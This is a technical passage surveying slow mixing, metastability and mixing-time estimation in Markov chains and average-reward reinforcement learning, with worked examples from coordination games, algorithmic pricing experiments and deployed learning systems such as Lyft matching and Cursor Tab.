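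One can also describe a region by its quasi-stationary distribution, which is the distribution over the region's states that the chain approaches given that it has not yet left. If the chain starts from that distribution, it has the same probability θ of leaving at every step, so it is still inside after t steps with probability $(1-\theta)^t$. For pair A the quasi-stationary distribution is an even split and θ equals p. The distribution covers only runs that have not left, so it does not show how likely the chain is to leave, and θ has to be stated separately.

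Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2011), in *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*, call a distribution (ε, T)-metastable if a chain that starts from it stays within total variation distance ε of it for at least T steps. The pseudo-mixing time from a given state is the number of steps the chain takes to come within ε of that distribution. In the example, the even split over A is (0.01, 5,000)-metastable, and its pseudo-mixing time from A1 is 18 steps.

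A metastable distribution can be spread over more than one region. If a coin toss decides which pair the chain starts in, the distribution over all four states stays within 0.01 of its starting value for about 20,000 steps. Its average reward is 0.5, which describes a large collection of runs but no single run. Auletta and colleagues prove that this happens when players arranged in a ring choose between two equally good options and each prefers to match the neighbours. From any starting pattern, the chain comes close to a metastable mixture of "everyone chose the first" and "everyone chose the second" within a number of steps polynomial in the number of players. The weights in the mixture nearly equal the shares of players who began with each option.

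These results concern particular chains. A more general one comes from Liu, Mohanty and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Stationary Distributions*, who ask what any reversible chain does before it mixes. They measure the distance between a distribution ν and the stationary distribution π by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_s\nu(s)\ln\frac{\nu(s)}{\pi(s)}$$

which is zero only when the two are equal. A distribution is ε-locally stationary if, when the chain runs in continuous time, this divergence is falling at a rate of at most ε. The theorem is that, if one picks a time uniformly at random between 0 and

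$$T=\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\pi_{min}}$$

then the chain's distribution at that time is ε-locally stationary with probability at least 1 − δ, wherever the chain started.

The theorem holds because the divergence starts at no more than $\ln(1/\pi_{min})$, never rises and cannot go below zero. If it fell by more than ε per step for more than a share δ of T steps, it would fall by more than δεT in total, which is impossible once δεT reaches $\ln(1/\pi_{min})$. In the four-state chain $\pi_{min}$ is 1/6, so with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.1 the theorem requires about 18,000 steps. The chain settles much sooner. A hundred steps after starting in A1, its divergence is still about 1.1 but is falling by less than 0.00002 per step.

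Local stationarity is a weaker property than metastability. *Markov Chains Approximate Message Passing* (2025) uses the fact that a locally stationary distribution changes little over a few steps, but small changes can add up. An unbiased random walk on a circle of a million places satisfies the definition with ε = 0.001 after about 500 steps, although nothing holds the walker in place and any reward that varies around the circle will keep drifting. The paper's theorem also requires reversibility, which few policies have.

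Some quantities get close to their long-run values long before the chain mixes. Liu and colleagues study a chain that searches a network for a large set of points, no two of which are linked. At each step it picks a random point and randomly adds or removes it, provided the set still contains no linked points. In networks with n points, at most d links per point and no triangles, this chain can need exponentially many steps to mix once d is 6 or more. Yet after a number of steps proportional to nd⁴, the expected size of its set is at least about (n ln d)/(4d), within a constant factor of what the stationary distribution is known to guarantee. The usual proof for the stationary distribution adds up contributions from each point and its neighbours, and it relies only on the probabilities that these points are in the set, given the rest of the network. Those probabilities are already nearly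 right in a locally stationary distribution. An agent's reward might be predictable early for a similar reason, but someone would have to prove it for that reward.

### Conventions and rare mistakes

Game theorists met the same problem when they used a long-run distribution to predict which convention a population would adopt. Suppose ten players each choose between two incompatible text editors, A and B, and earn the average payoff from being matched with each of the other nine. These payoffs come from an example in Weidenholzer's *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (2010), a survey of this research:

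| | Other player uses A | Other player uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Use A | 3 | 2 |
| Use B | 0 | 4 |

"Everyone uses A" and "everyone uses B" are both Nash equilibria, meaning that no player gains by switching alone. Players score higher if everyone uses B than if everyone uses A, but A is safer because it averages 2.5 against an opponent equally likely to use either, while B averages 2. Theorists call B payoff-dominant and A risk-dominant.

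In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) model players who adjust to what is currently successful but occasionally choose at random. These mistakes can take the population from any state to any other, so it has a single stationary distribution. As their probability shrinks to zero, the distribution usually concentrates on one equilibrium, which is called stochastically stable. H. Peyton Young found a similar result the same year for players who remember only a sample of recent rounds. In two-option coordination games like this one, the distribution concentrates on the risk-dominant equilibrium in both models.

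To see how long that takes, suppose everyone starts with B. In each round all players choose the best reply to the previous round, and each errs with chance 0.01. If three players err, B is still the best reply for everyone, and the population returns to it. If four err, the other six each see four users of A among nine opponents. A now pays them 22/9 and B pays 20/9, so they switch, and a round later the whole population uses A. The chance of at least four errors in one round is

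$$\binom{10}{4}(0.01)^4(0.99)^6+\dots\approx2.0\times10^{-6}$$

so the expected wait is about half a million rounds. Going back from A to B takes seven simultaneous errors, which happens about once in 860 billion rounds. In the long run the population therefore uses B in fewer than one round in a million.

The average payoff, allowing for errors, is about 3.94 per round around B and 2.96 around A. The long-run average is 2.96, but a population that starts at B has an 82% chance of staying there for 100,000 rounds. Someone who can choose where the population starts should therefore prefer B for a deployment of that length, even though the long-run criterion rejects that equilibrium.

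Larger populations take far longer. With 100 players, 40 must err at once, and the wait is about 10⁵² rounds. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) concluded that when everyone in a large population interacts with everyone else, history largely determines play over a finite horizon. In *Muddling Through*, Binmore and Samuelson (1994) proposed the term "long run" for the timescale on which the population reaches an equilibrium that depends on where it started, and "ultralong run" for the timescale on which random shocks move it between equilibria often enough that its history no longer matters.

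### Ways to shorten the wait

Ellison also showed that the wait depends on who meets whom. If the 100 players sit in a ring and each interacts only with the two neighbours, A is the best reply for anyone with at least one neighbour who uses it. When a single player switches to A by mistake, both neighbours therefore switch in the next round, and their neighbours switch in the round after that. With an error rate of 0.01, one of the 100 players errs per round on average, so A soon starts to spread from several places. Nearly everyone uses it within about 30 rounds, compared with a wait of 10⁵² rounds when everyone interacts. Weidenholzer gives the general comparison for a small error rate ε. If each player has k neighbours on each side, the wait grows no faster than $\varepsilon^{-k}$ as ε shrinks, whatever the size of the population. If everyone interacts, the exponent grows in proportion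 to the number of players.

The ring has no large metastable region around B, because one player's mistake can start the change on its own. Ellison (2000) generalises this in *Basins of Attraction*. Change is faster when it can proceed in small steps between stable intermediate states, because the necessary mistakes then don't have to happen at the same time.

A population without local structure can also change quickly if its players are noisy enough. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, study players who choose each option with a probability that rises smoothly with its payoff. They prove that the wait grows exponentially with the number of players when noise is below a critical level, but stays bounded for any number of players when noise is above it. With enough noise, there are always some players choosing A, which makes A more attractive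 to the others, so its share climbs steadily without many players having to err at once. If players err about 5% of the time at the start and each revises once per period on average, most of the population switches within roughly 20 to 50 periods. This answers the objection only for populations with noise above the critical level.

Engineers who use such games to coordinate machines can choose the learning rule. *Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games* (Borowski and Marden, 2015) modifies log-linear learning, a rule much like the one Kreindler and Young analyse. In the worst case, log-linear learning takes time exponential in the number of players to reach the best configuration. The modified rule takes time roughly proportional to the number of players, provided that payoffs depend only on total behaviour within a fixed number of groups.

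Changing the noise can also change the prediction. Binmore and Samuelson shorten the wait by letting players learn imperfectly, so that a single mutation can start a drift out of an equilibrium, but their model sometimes selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium instead. Weidenholzer recounts a related objection from James Bergin and Barton Lipman, who let the error rate depend on the current convention. If the ten players err with probability 0.01 under A but only 0.0001 under B, where they are more satisfied, leaving B takes about 50 trillion rounds, and they spend 98% of the long run in B. The payoffs within each convention barely change, so the long-run forecast has reversed because of events that few observers would ever see.

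Researchers still use stochastic stability to select equilibria. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves which equilibria are stochastically stable in sufficiently large populations, for players with different attitudes to risk. The chain can take longest to mix when the population is large.

### Six years of hourly prices

In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trains two agents that set prices for competing firms and maximise average profit per period, and reports how long they took to reach their outcome. Frick chose average reward partly to avoid picking a discount factor for short periods. A factor of 0.99 per half-hour compounds to about 10⁻⁷⁷ over a year.

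Earlier experiments with Q-learning, an older method that updates a table of values one entry at a time, took about a million periods to reach collusion. Frick's agents could do so within 50,000, or about six years if prices change hourly. Each simulation ran for a fixed 50,000 periods, so this figure is not a measured convergence time. By the end, profits were on average about 30% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

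High prices can result from a failure to learn rather than from collusion, so Frick tested whether an agent could profit by deviating. In each test, one agent switched for one period to the price that would earn it the most against its rival's last price. The deviation was unprofitable in 36% of these tests because the rival responded with lower prices. This share had been 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level, and 29% after 30,000, so it had not changed steadily in one direction.

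In one representative simulation, the trained agents had two stable price levels, one high and one close to competitive. They returned to the high level after a small price cut but moved to the low level after a large one. Frick had stopped the learning and removed the randomness from the agents' choices for this evaluation, so only an outside disturbance could move them between the two levels. The profit at either level is therefore a local average, and the starting prices determine which one applies. The long-run objective gives no weight to the six years of learning, although a firm would have to pay for them.

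### Using a local average

A designer who knows the starting region can use that region's local average to forecast reward and compare policies over moderate horizons. Suppose the four-state chain is compared with a policy that earns 0.7 at every step. Starting from pair A, the chain has the higher expected total reward for horizons up to about 200,000 steps, although its gain is only 0.4. Starting from pair B, its expected total is lower at every horizon longer than a few steps. The better policy can therefore depend on the starting region, even for deployments of the same length.

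The length of time for which the forecast holds depends on two numbers that the local average does not include, the exit rate and the average reward on the other side. Rearranging the earlier approximation, the expected average stays within ε of $g_A$ for as long as

$$T<\frac{2\varepsilon}{p\,|g_A-g_B|}$$

Suppose instead that B is a serious failure with a reward of −1,000 per step, and everything else is unchanged. The local average in A is still 0.8, and 98% of runs have never left A after 10,000 steps. But the limit on T falls from about 17,000 steps to 10, while the advantage of starting in A1 takes 100 steps to fade. So there is no horizon at which 0.8 is a reliable forecast of the expected average to within 0.01. At 10,000 steps the expected average is about −9 per step, yet a record of steady reward from pair A looks the same in both cases.

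## How slow mixing is detected, and what has been measured

Whether an observer can tell a settled chain from one that hasn't left its starting region depends on whether they can watch only one run, restart the agent in chosen states, or watch many agents at once.

### What one run in one region reveals

If the four-state chain starts in A1, a 10,000-step run will probably stay in pair A and average about 0.8, while the gain is 0.4. A common check compares the averages of the run's two halves. Within A, the average over 5,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 0.0085, so the halves typically differ by about 0.01 and the run passes. Any other check that uses only this run has the same weakness, because a run that hasn't left A looks exactly like a run of a chain with no other states.

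The record does give a statistical upper bound on how often the chain leaves. If the chance of leaving were above 3 in 10,000 per step, at least 95% of such runs would include an exit. An observer who has seen none can be fairly confident that the chance of leaving within the next 100 steps is below 3%. The observer can therefore make forecasts over periods much shorter than the record, provided they know how bad the rewards elsewhere could be. The record contains no information about those rewards or about how long the chain would stay there.

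The mixing time depends on how the chain behaves in states the observer hasn't seen. Suppose a chain moves from A to B with probability one in a million per step. If it returns from B with probability 1/2 per step, its mixing time is 2 and it spends almost all its time in A. If it returns with probability one in a million, its mixing time is about 347,000 and it spends half its time in A. In both cases, 99% of 10,000-step records that start in A contain only A. If A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, the first chain has a gain of almost exactly 1 and the second has a gain of 1/2.

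### Estimating the mixing time from one run

*Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015) gave the first procedure for computing a confidence interval for the mixing time from a single run alone. It applies to reversible chains with finitely many states. The procedure counts how often each state follows each other state, estimates the spectral gap from the counts, and converts the gap into a range for the mixing time. The width of the interval shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the run's length.

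However, if a run never leaves A, an interval that is valid for every chain can't be informative. It must nearly always include both 2 and 347,000, because either chain could have produced that run.

Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in an expanded paper with the same title, worked out how long the run has to be. Let d be the number of states, γ the spectral gap and $\pi_{min}$ the smallest stationary probability. To estimate the gap to within a constant factor, the necessary and sufficient run lengths n are roughly

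$$\frac{d\ln d}{\gamma}+\frac{1}{\pi_{min}}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{\gamma\,\pi_{min}}$$

ignoring constants, and logarithmic factors in the second expression. The first applies to the hardest chains, and the second is enough for any reversible chain. If every state is equally likely in the long run, the two nearly agree.

The $1/\pi_{min}$ term comes from rare states. Hsu and colleagues prove that it applies even to two-state chains that mix within two steps. If the rarer state's stationary probability can be as low as one in a million, then for any method given only 250,000 steps, there is such a chain on which its estimate of the gap is off by at least 1/8 with probability at least 3/8. Because of the other term, the run may need to average about ln(d)/γ visits per state.

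Estimating very small gaps requires a further technique. The symmetric chain that switches once in a million steps has a gap of 0.000002, far smaller than an estimation error of 0.01. Hsu and colleagues therefore look at every second state of the run, then every fourth, and so on, until the estimated gap is above 0.31. For this chain, with perfect estimates, that happens at every 262,144th state, where the gap is 0.41. An error of 0.01 at that spacing changes the final estimate of the original gap by only about 3%. The run still has to be long enough to contain several switches.

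These requirements can't be met in practice for large state spaces. About 100 random swaps mix a deck of cards, but the deck has 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders. Ignoring the constant, the lower bound for a chain with that many states and the same spectral gap is about 3 × 10⁷¹ steps. A mathematician can calculate the mixing time from the shuffle's rule, but an observer who must allow for every reversible chain can't learn it by watching. *Quasi-optimal quantum Markov chain spectral gap estimation* (2026) notes that, in general, the work needed to estimate the mixing time grows linearly with the number of states, while the work needed to mix can grow only logarithmically.

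The ordinary spectral gap is a poor guide for the non-reversible chains that most policies produce. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains*, instead estimate the pseudo-spectral gap, which Paulin introduced in 2015. To calculate it, one takes k steps of the chain followed by k steps of the time-reversed chain, finds the spectral gap of this combined move, and divides by k. The pseudo-spectral gap is the largest of these values over all k.

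Using only k = 1 could be misleading. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads to state 3, and state 3 leads to 1 or stays put with equal chance. This chain mixes in three steps. But one step forward from state 1 and one step back always returns to state 1, so the gap for k = 1 is zero. *Improved Estimation of Relaxation Time in Non-reversible Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2022) shows that estimating the pseudo-spectral gap takes about as much data as estimating the ordinary gap for a reversible chain. The amount of data needed still depends on how rare the rarest state is.

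Wolfer and Alquier (2024), in *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time*, reduce the influence of rare states by changing the target. Instead of using the worst starting state, the average-mixing time weights each starting state's distance from stationarity by its stationary probability, so a state that the chain almost never visits hardly counts. They can estimate it within a tolerance from a run of about

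$$\frac{t_{mix}\,d^2}{\xi^2}$$

steps, up to logarithmic factors, where ξ is the chosen threshold of distance. The smallest stationary probability no longer appears, but the ordinary mixing time does, so the run still has to outlast the slow movement between regions.

Judd and Esposito (2026), in *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time*, prove that this is largely unavoidable. In one of their hard cases, the chain has two metastable regions. It stays in the same state on most steps and has a small chance of jumping to the other region. By one of their theorems, a run must last at least about 12 mixing times for a threshold of 1/20, a tolerance of 1% and 95% confidence. In a more elaborate version, the evidence is spread over many pairs of states, and the required length also grows almost as the square of the number of states. This result applies only to tolerances below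 about one in a million. Another of their bounds covers many more thresholds and tolerances, but its constant is about 10⁻¹⁷, which is so small that the bound only shows how the required length grows.

### Restarting the chain

Detection is much easier when the observer can restart the chain in any state. For example, 10,000-step runs of the four-state chain have an expected average of 0.794 when started from A1 and 0.203 when started from B1. *Estimating Hitting Times Locally At Scale* (2025) describes a systematic version of this check, in which the observer repeatedly restarts the chain in each state, records where it is after t steps, and tests whether the resulting distributions are close. The smallest t at which they pass this test gives an upper bound on the mixing time at a given tolerance.

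This requires a list of the states and a way to put the agent into each of them. A simulator can provide both, but only for the states its designers included. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi object that deployed agents can rarely reset their environment or return to an earlier situation. For example, an agent that controls a city's traffic cannot restore earlier conditions to try another policy.

### Learning without a known mixing time

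A learning algorithm that maximises the gain needs a rule for how much data to collect before using an estimate. Many algorithms set this amount from an upper bound on the mixing time, which they take as an input. Several newer ones don't need the bound but require other assumptions.

Zahavy and colleagues use coupling from the past, a method James Propp and David Wilson published in 1996, to draw a state exactly from the stationary distribution. The algorithm starts one simulation from every state and merges any two that meet. If it stopped as soon as all of them had merged, the sample could be biased. In a two-state example from Zahavy and colleagues, the simulations can meet only in one state, so stopping then would always return that state, although the chain spends a third of its time in the other.

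The algorithm therefore fixes the end of the simulations at time zero and moves their start further back, reusing the same random choices for the steps it has already simulated. Eventually every starting state leads to the same state at time zero. Simulations started even earlier would also end in that state, so it is an exact draw from the stationary distribution.

The method requires a simulator that can be set to any state, and every policy's chain must be ergodic, which here means that it converges to the same stationary distribution from every state. Zahavy and colleagues show that merging can take a number of steps proportional to the number of states times the mixing time. For the chain that switches once in a million steps, the two simulations merge when exactly one of them switches, which takes 500,000 steps on average. The algorithm can detect when it has run long enough, but it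 has to run for about as long as the chain takes to mix.

Patel, Suttle and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Global Optimality for Practical Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, study an algorithm that learns from ordinary runs. It is a policy-gradient method, which repeatedly changes a policy's parameters in the direction that it estimates will raise the average reward. An earlier method collects

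$$16\,t_{hit}\,t_{mix}\sqrt{T}\,(\log T)^2$$

steps before each change, where T is the total number of steps available for training and $t_{hit}$ is one over the smallest stationary probability. With the hurrying robot's values of 3.5 and 6, and natural logarithms, T must be about 40 billion before there is enough data for even one change.

The algorithm that Patel and colleagues analyse chooses the length of each run at random. It uses 2 steps with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on up to a maximum. For a run of $2^J$ steps, the estimate is

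$$h^0+2^J\left(h^J-h^{J-1}\right)$$

where $h^j$ is the average gradient estimate over the first $2^j$ steps. If the chosen length exceeds the maximum, the algorithm uses $h^0$ alone. Longer runs are rarer, and the factor $2^J$ exactly compensates for this. When one takes the expected value, all the intermediate averages cancel and only the one for the longest permitted run remains. With a maximum of 1,024 steps, the estimate has the same expected value as an average over 1,024 steps but uses only about 10 steps on average. The price is a larger variance.

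This algorithm needs no simulator and no value for the mixing time. It assumes that every policy has a unique stationary distribution, and the bound on its error still grows with the square root of the largest mixing time. In a navigation task on a grid, it earned more reward than the earlier method. But using runs of random length can't reveal a region the agent has never entered. If a run of 1,024 steps would almost certainly stay in A, an estimate that approximates the result of such a run describes only A.

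Another approach uses discounting but raises the discount factor during training, which gradually lengthens the agent's horizon. Jin, Blanchet and colleagues (2024) do this in *Feasible Q-Learning for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They need a simulator and a finite mixing time for every policy, but they don't need to estimate that mixing time. To estimate the best possible gain, they set the discount factor at iteration t to $1-t^{-1/5}$, so the effective horizon is only $t^{1/5}$ steps. The horizon is about 16 steps after a million iterations, and reaching 1,000 steps takes 10¹⁵ iterations. Their guarantee for finding a policy within ε of the best gain requires a number of samples that grows as $(t_{mix}/\varepsilon)^8$. They acknowledge a great deal of room for improvement.

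Later guarantees are far better when a simulator is available. Tuynman and colleagues can estimate the journey time D, their substitute for the span, to within a factor of four. Their method doesn't require knowing the span, but it assumes that some policy can get the agent from any state to any other. The guarantee still requires on the order of D² samples for each state and action. For the robot with the slow mechanic, D is about a million, so D² is about a trillion.

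*Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) addresses the harder problem of matching the best possible dependence on the span itself without knowing the span. According to *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026), learners with a simulator can now achieve the optimal rates in terms of either the span or D without prior knowledge, up to logarithmic factors. Its own method also removes the logarithmic factors for D.

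An agent without a simulator has to find out by acting. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) shows how this can lose reward, using two environments that look the same at first. In both, the agent can stay put for a reward of 1/2 per step, or give up that reward for a 1/B chance of reaching a second state, which is worth reaching only in the first environment. An agent that doesn't know how large the span might be has to search for on the order of B steps to do well in the first environment, but searching that long in the second loses reward on the order of B. If the agent knew in advance that the span was at most 1/2, it could rule out the first environment and wouldn't need to search.

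In small environments, an agent can calculate a policy's long-run behavior instead of waiting to observe it. Riemer and colleagues estimate the table of transition probabilities from experience, then solve equations for the stationary distribution of each candidate policy. On a 25 by 25 grid, the agent's average shortfall over 100,000 steps was 0.016 per step, compared with 0.057 for ordinary Q-learning. However, Zahavy and colleagues point out that a nearly correct table can give a stationary distribution very different from the true one. For example, if states A and B each have a one-in-a-million chance of switching to the other at each step, overestimating A's chance by one in a million changes the calculated share of time in A from 1/2 to 1/3.

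*Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) presents an algorithm that keeps the policies it tries close to a known policy that mixes quickly, so they also mix quickly and keep visiting every state and action. This could suit a robot whose owner wants to improve a policy already known to be safe. The algorithm would also bias the agent against any good policy that mixes slowly, such as the search that pays off after decades.

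### Seven games and five simulated robots

In 2022, Riemer and colleagues presented the best-known attempt to measure mixing times in larger environments. They wanted to know how mixing times grow as agents take on more tasks and spend longer on each.

Riemer and colleagues' theory covers families of environments that grow in a regular way and contain regions with an interior and a boundary. The agent can leave a region only from its boundary, so the average number of steps per visit is at least the region's stationary probability divided by its boundary's. For example, suppose a region is a 100-by-100 grid and the policy spends equal time in each cell. The boundary contains 396 of the 10,000 cells, so an average visit lasts at least 25 steps. If the region holds at most half the stationary probability, the bottleneck bound then gives a mixing time of at least 6 steps. Doubling the grid's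 side length roughly doubles both lower bounds. They conclude that the best policy's mixing time grows at least as fast as some power of the number of states.

In a first experiment, an agent learned to reach goals in a 10 by 10 by 10 grid, with between 1 and 1,000 possible goals. The goal changed at a fixed interval, set between 100 and 10,000 steps. The agent earned 1 for each step towards the goal, so a perfect policy would average 1 and random movement 0.5. Training lasted 10,000 steps and was repeated 300 times for each setting. When there were many goals and each lasted a long time, the trained agent did little better than random movement. This shows that learning is hard under those conditions, but it doesn't measure a mixing time.

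The main measurements used policies that other people had already trained, and these policies did not learn during the measurement. One set played seven Atari games: *Breakout*, *Pong*, *Space Invaders*, *Beam Rider*, *Enduro*, *Seaquest* and *Q\*bert*. The other controlled five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Swimmer. The environment switched at random between tasks after a fixed number of steps, and the policy for the new task took over each time.

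Mixing time can be measured as how long the average reward takes to settle within a given percentage (the tolerance) of the long-run average. In experiments with 2, 4 and 6 Atari games, 1,000 steps per game and a tolerance of 10%, this time grew roughly in proportion to the number of games. With seven games and task lengths of 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 steps, it grew roughly in proportion to the task length.

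Riemer and colleagues then extrapolated to a common research setting with six Atari games and 50 million steps per game. They predicted that the average would take about 5 billion steps to settle within 10% and about 15 billion to settle within 5%. At 60 steps a second, that is 2.6 and 7.9 years.

### How much of the wait is slow mixing

Part of the theory rests on a mistaken step. Riemer and colleagues define the diameter as the longest expected time to reach one state from another, then apply the rule that the mixing time is at least half the diameter. That rule applies when the diameter counts links between states, and it fails for expected times. For example, a chain that redraws its state uniformly at every step mixes in one step, even though reaching a particular state can take much longer on average. The argument from regions and boundaries doesn't depend on this step, although its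 general form relies on a first-order approximation of how probabilities change as the environment grows.

The mistake affects what the theory predicts for the games. Riemer and colleagues use the diameter to argue that the mixing time must grow with the task length multiplied by the number of tasks. The bottleneck bound gives only a quarter of the task length, because the average length of a visit to one task doesn't depend on the number of tasks. If the environment picks the next task at random, every task is equally likely after one switch.

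The estimator makes the settling time look longer than it is. The return mixing time depends on the expected average reward, but the estimator follows the realised average from each of a sample of starting points in one run. It records when each average enters the tolerance band for the last time, then takes the mean over the starting points. An average that leaves the band by chance therefore counts as unsettled. If an agent earns 1 or 0 on each toss of a fair coin, then from the first step onward its expected average equals the gain, yet this estimator would report well over 100 steps for a tolerance of 10%.

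The extrapolation allows a rough check on how much this matters. The effect of the starting state falls as 1/T, so if that effect is the cause, halving the tolerance should double the wait. Scatter falls as 1/√T, so if scatter is the cause, halving the tolerance should quadruple the wait. The reported wait triples, which is between the two predictions.

Its absolute size also fits scatter better. Suppose that a typical game's reward rate differs from the average by about as much as the average itself, and that the environment picks each game independently. If the agent starts in a game that pays twice the average, its head start is worth one task length of average reward. That gives the following waits, in task lengths of 50 million steps:

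| Source of the error | Wait for 10% | Wait for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting task only | 10 | 20 |
| Scatter only | 100 | 400 |
| Extrapolation by Riemer and colleagues | 100 | 300 |

The assumed difference between games is a guess, so the close match at 10% may be luck. Still, the starting task alone would have to matter about ten times as much to explain the result. One possible reason for a ratio below four is that the runs lasted only 1,000 task lengths, so the estimator couldn't record the longest waits. The long-run average used for comparison also came from a run of that length and, under the same assumptions, would be off by about 3%.

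Scatter could also explain why the wait grew with the number of games. If one game gives far more reward than the others, adding games makes that game rarer, and the average depends on how often it happens to come up. The number of tasks needed for a given relative error then grows in proportion to the number of games minus one. This would happen even if the task after a single switch were independent of the starting task.

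The 5 billion steps are therefore best read as how long one run must last before its average is likely to be close to the gain. That is useful to someone with a single agent, but it isn't an estimate of the mixing time. The finding that the wait grows with task length is more secure, because longer tasks should lengthen the wait whether it comes from the starting task or from scatter.

No one seems to have published a replication. Patel and colleagues cite the study to argue that mixing times matter, but their own experiment compares learning algorithms and doesn't repeat the measurement. The study is also from 2022 and covers fixed game-playing policies, so it is weak evidence about the language-model agents now in use.

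### Switchback experiments and mobile health

Companies that run deployed agents usually want to know whether a new policy beats the old one, and they can often find out without estimating a mixing time. The ride-hailing company Lyft matches drivers to passengers hundreds of millions of times a year, according to Behdin and colleagues, or about three times a second for every 100 million matches. In 2021 Lyft deployed a matching policy that keeps learning from the outcomes of its decisions, and the company attributes more than $30 million in additional annual revenue to it.

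Before the global rollout, Lyft tested the system with switchback experiments, in which a whole market alternates between two policies. Testing both policies at once on different passengers would give misleading results, because the passengers share the same drivers. But alternating can also mislead, because each period starts with the drivers where the other policy left them.

Behdin and colleagues don't report how long Lyft's periods lasted or how long the effects carried over, but an invented example shows why both matter. Suppose the new policy's whole advantage comes from where drivers end up, and the influence of their old positions fades with a time constant of 20 minutes. If the policies alternate every hour, the measured difference between them is 40% of the true long-run difference. Discarding the first half hour of each period raises it to 78%. Six-hour periods, with nothing discarded,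 raise it to 89%.

An experiment of this kind can miss slower effects. If some drivers earn less under the new policy and leave the company over several months, the market has nearly the same drivers during both policies' periods. The comparison then shows which policy is better for the current pool of drivers. In the previous section's terms, it compares local averages.

Mobile health apps face the same problem over a longer time. Suppose an app decides five times a day whether to send a reminder to walk. Its designers can measure how far people walk in the next half hour, but reminders may also make people ignore the app later. If each decision has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a user tune out, 36% of users will have tuned out after 90 days (450 decisions). The record of one attentive user could easily show no sign of this.

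A trial with 100 people would show about 36 such cases, so many short runs can reveal an exit rate that one run can't. They can also reveal the gain if the designers record every relevant state and some participants start in each one. The designers can then estimate the rates at which people tune out and come back, and use them to calculate the long-run share of attentive users. But if every participant starts out attentive and people usually take years to come back, a 90-day trial contains almost no information about the rate of coming back.

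### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab, the code-completion system from the first section, handles about 4,600 requests a second. The developers replace its policy every 1.5 to 2 hours, so each version handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests. Behdin and colleagues report that the trained system made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them 28% more often.

With so many requests, the average immediate reward has very little scatter. But the requests come from many people at once, and each person uses a given version for at most two hours. If a developer's trust in the system changed about once in a million seconds of use, only 0.7% of developers would change their minds in that time. Collecting requests from more people would make the two-hour average more precise, but no one would use the policy for longer.

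The training objective is the reward for one suggestion, so it doesn't depend on these later effects. Suppose some accepted suggestions make code harder to maintain a month later. The policy would have gone through 360 to 480 versions in that month, and it would be difficult to tell which of them caused the problem.

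## Agents that keep learning and environments that change

The bounds on a policy's average reward assume that the policy stays fixed, but an agent that learns while it works keeps changing its policy. Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know whether hurrying or taking care is better, so it tries both and counts what happens. Its states follow one Markov chain while it hurries and another while it takes care. The owner can't calculate from either chain's mixing time how long the robot will take to discover that care is better. The robot's state and its counts together form a larger Markov chain, but the counts only grow, so that chain never returns to any of its states and has no stationary distribution.

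### Regret in a fixed environment

Theorists therefore compare a learner directly with the highest gain g* that any policy has. The learner's regret after T steps is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=T\,g^*-(r_0+r_1+\dots+r_{T-1})$$

If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average reward approaches g*, whatever policies it tried along the way. A bound on regret, divided by T, limits how far the learner's average reward over T steps can fall below g*, just as span/T limits the gap between a fixed policy's average reward over T steps and its long-run average.

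Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the diameter of a decision process to state such a bound. It is the journey time D from the earlier sections, the longest expected trip between two states by the fastest route:

$$D=\max_{s\neq s'}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\text{steps to reach }s'\mid s_0=s\right]$$

The robot's longest journey is from the depot to the workshop. It takes one step to get on the road, then an average of nine more steps of hurrying before the robot breaks down. So the diameter D is 10, even though no owner wants the robot to make this journey and the way back takes only four steps. The diameter matters because a learner must try actions with unknown effects. One of them may take it to a poor region, and getting back can take up to D steps on average.

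UCRL2, the algorithm that Jaksch and colleagues analysed, estimates rewards and transition probabilities from its experience. It picks the environment that allows the highest gain among those statistically consistent with that experience, and follows a policy that is nearly optimal there. If the choice was too optimistic, new data will eventually rule that environment out. The algorithm recomputes its policy only when it has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state, so it follows fixed policies for longer and longer stretches. The robot has four combinations of state and action, and each count can double only about 40 times in a trillion steps, so the robot changes its policy at most about 160 times.

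With S states, A actions per state and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of UCRL2 is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\ln(T/\delta)}$$

For the robot, S is 3, A is 2 and D is 10. With δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees an average shortfall of at most 0.01 per step after about 1.3 trillion steps. For the first 430 million steps, the bound is larger than T/3, the most the robot could lose in T steps. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.05 per step takes 45 billion steps, but a robot that always hurries and never learns has a long-run shortfall of 1/21, or about 0.048.

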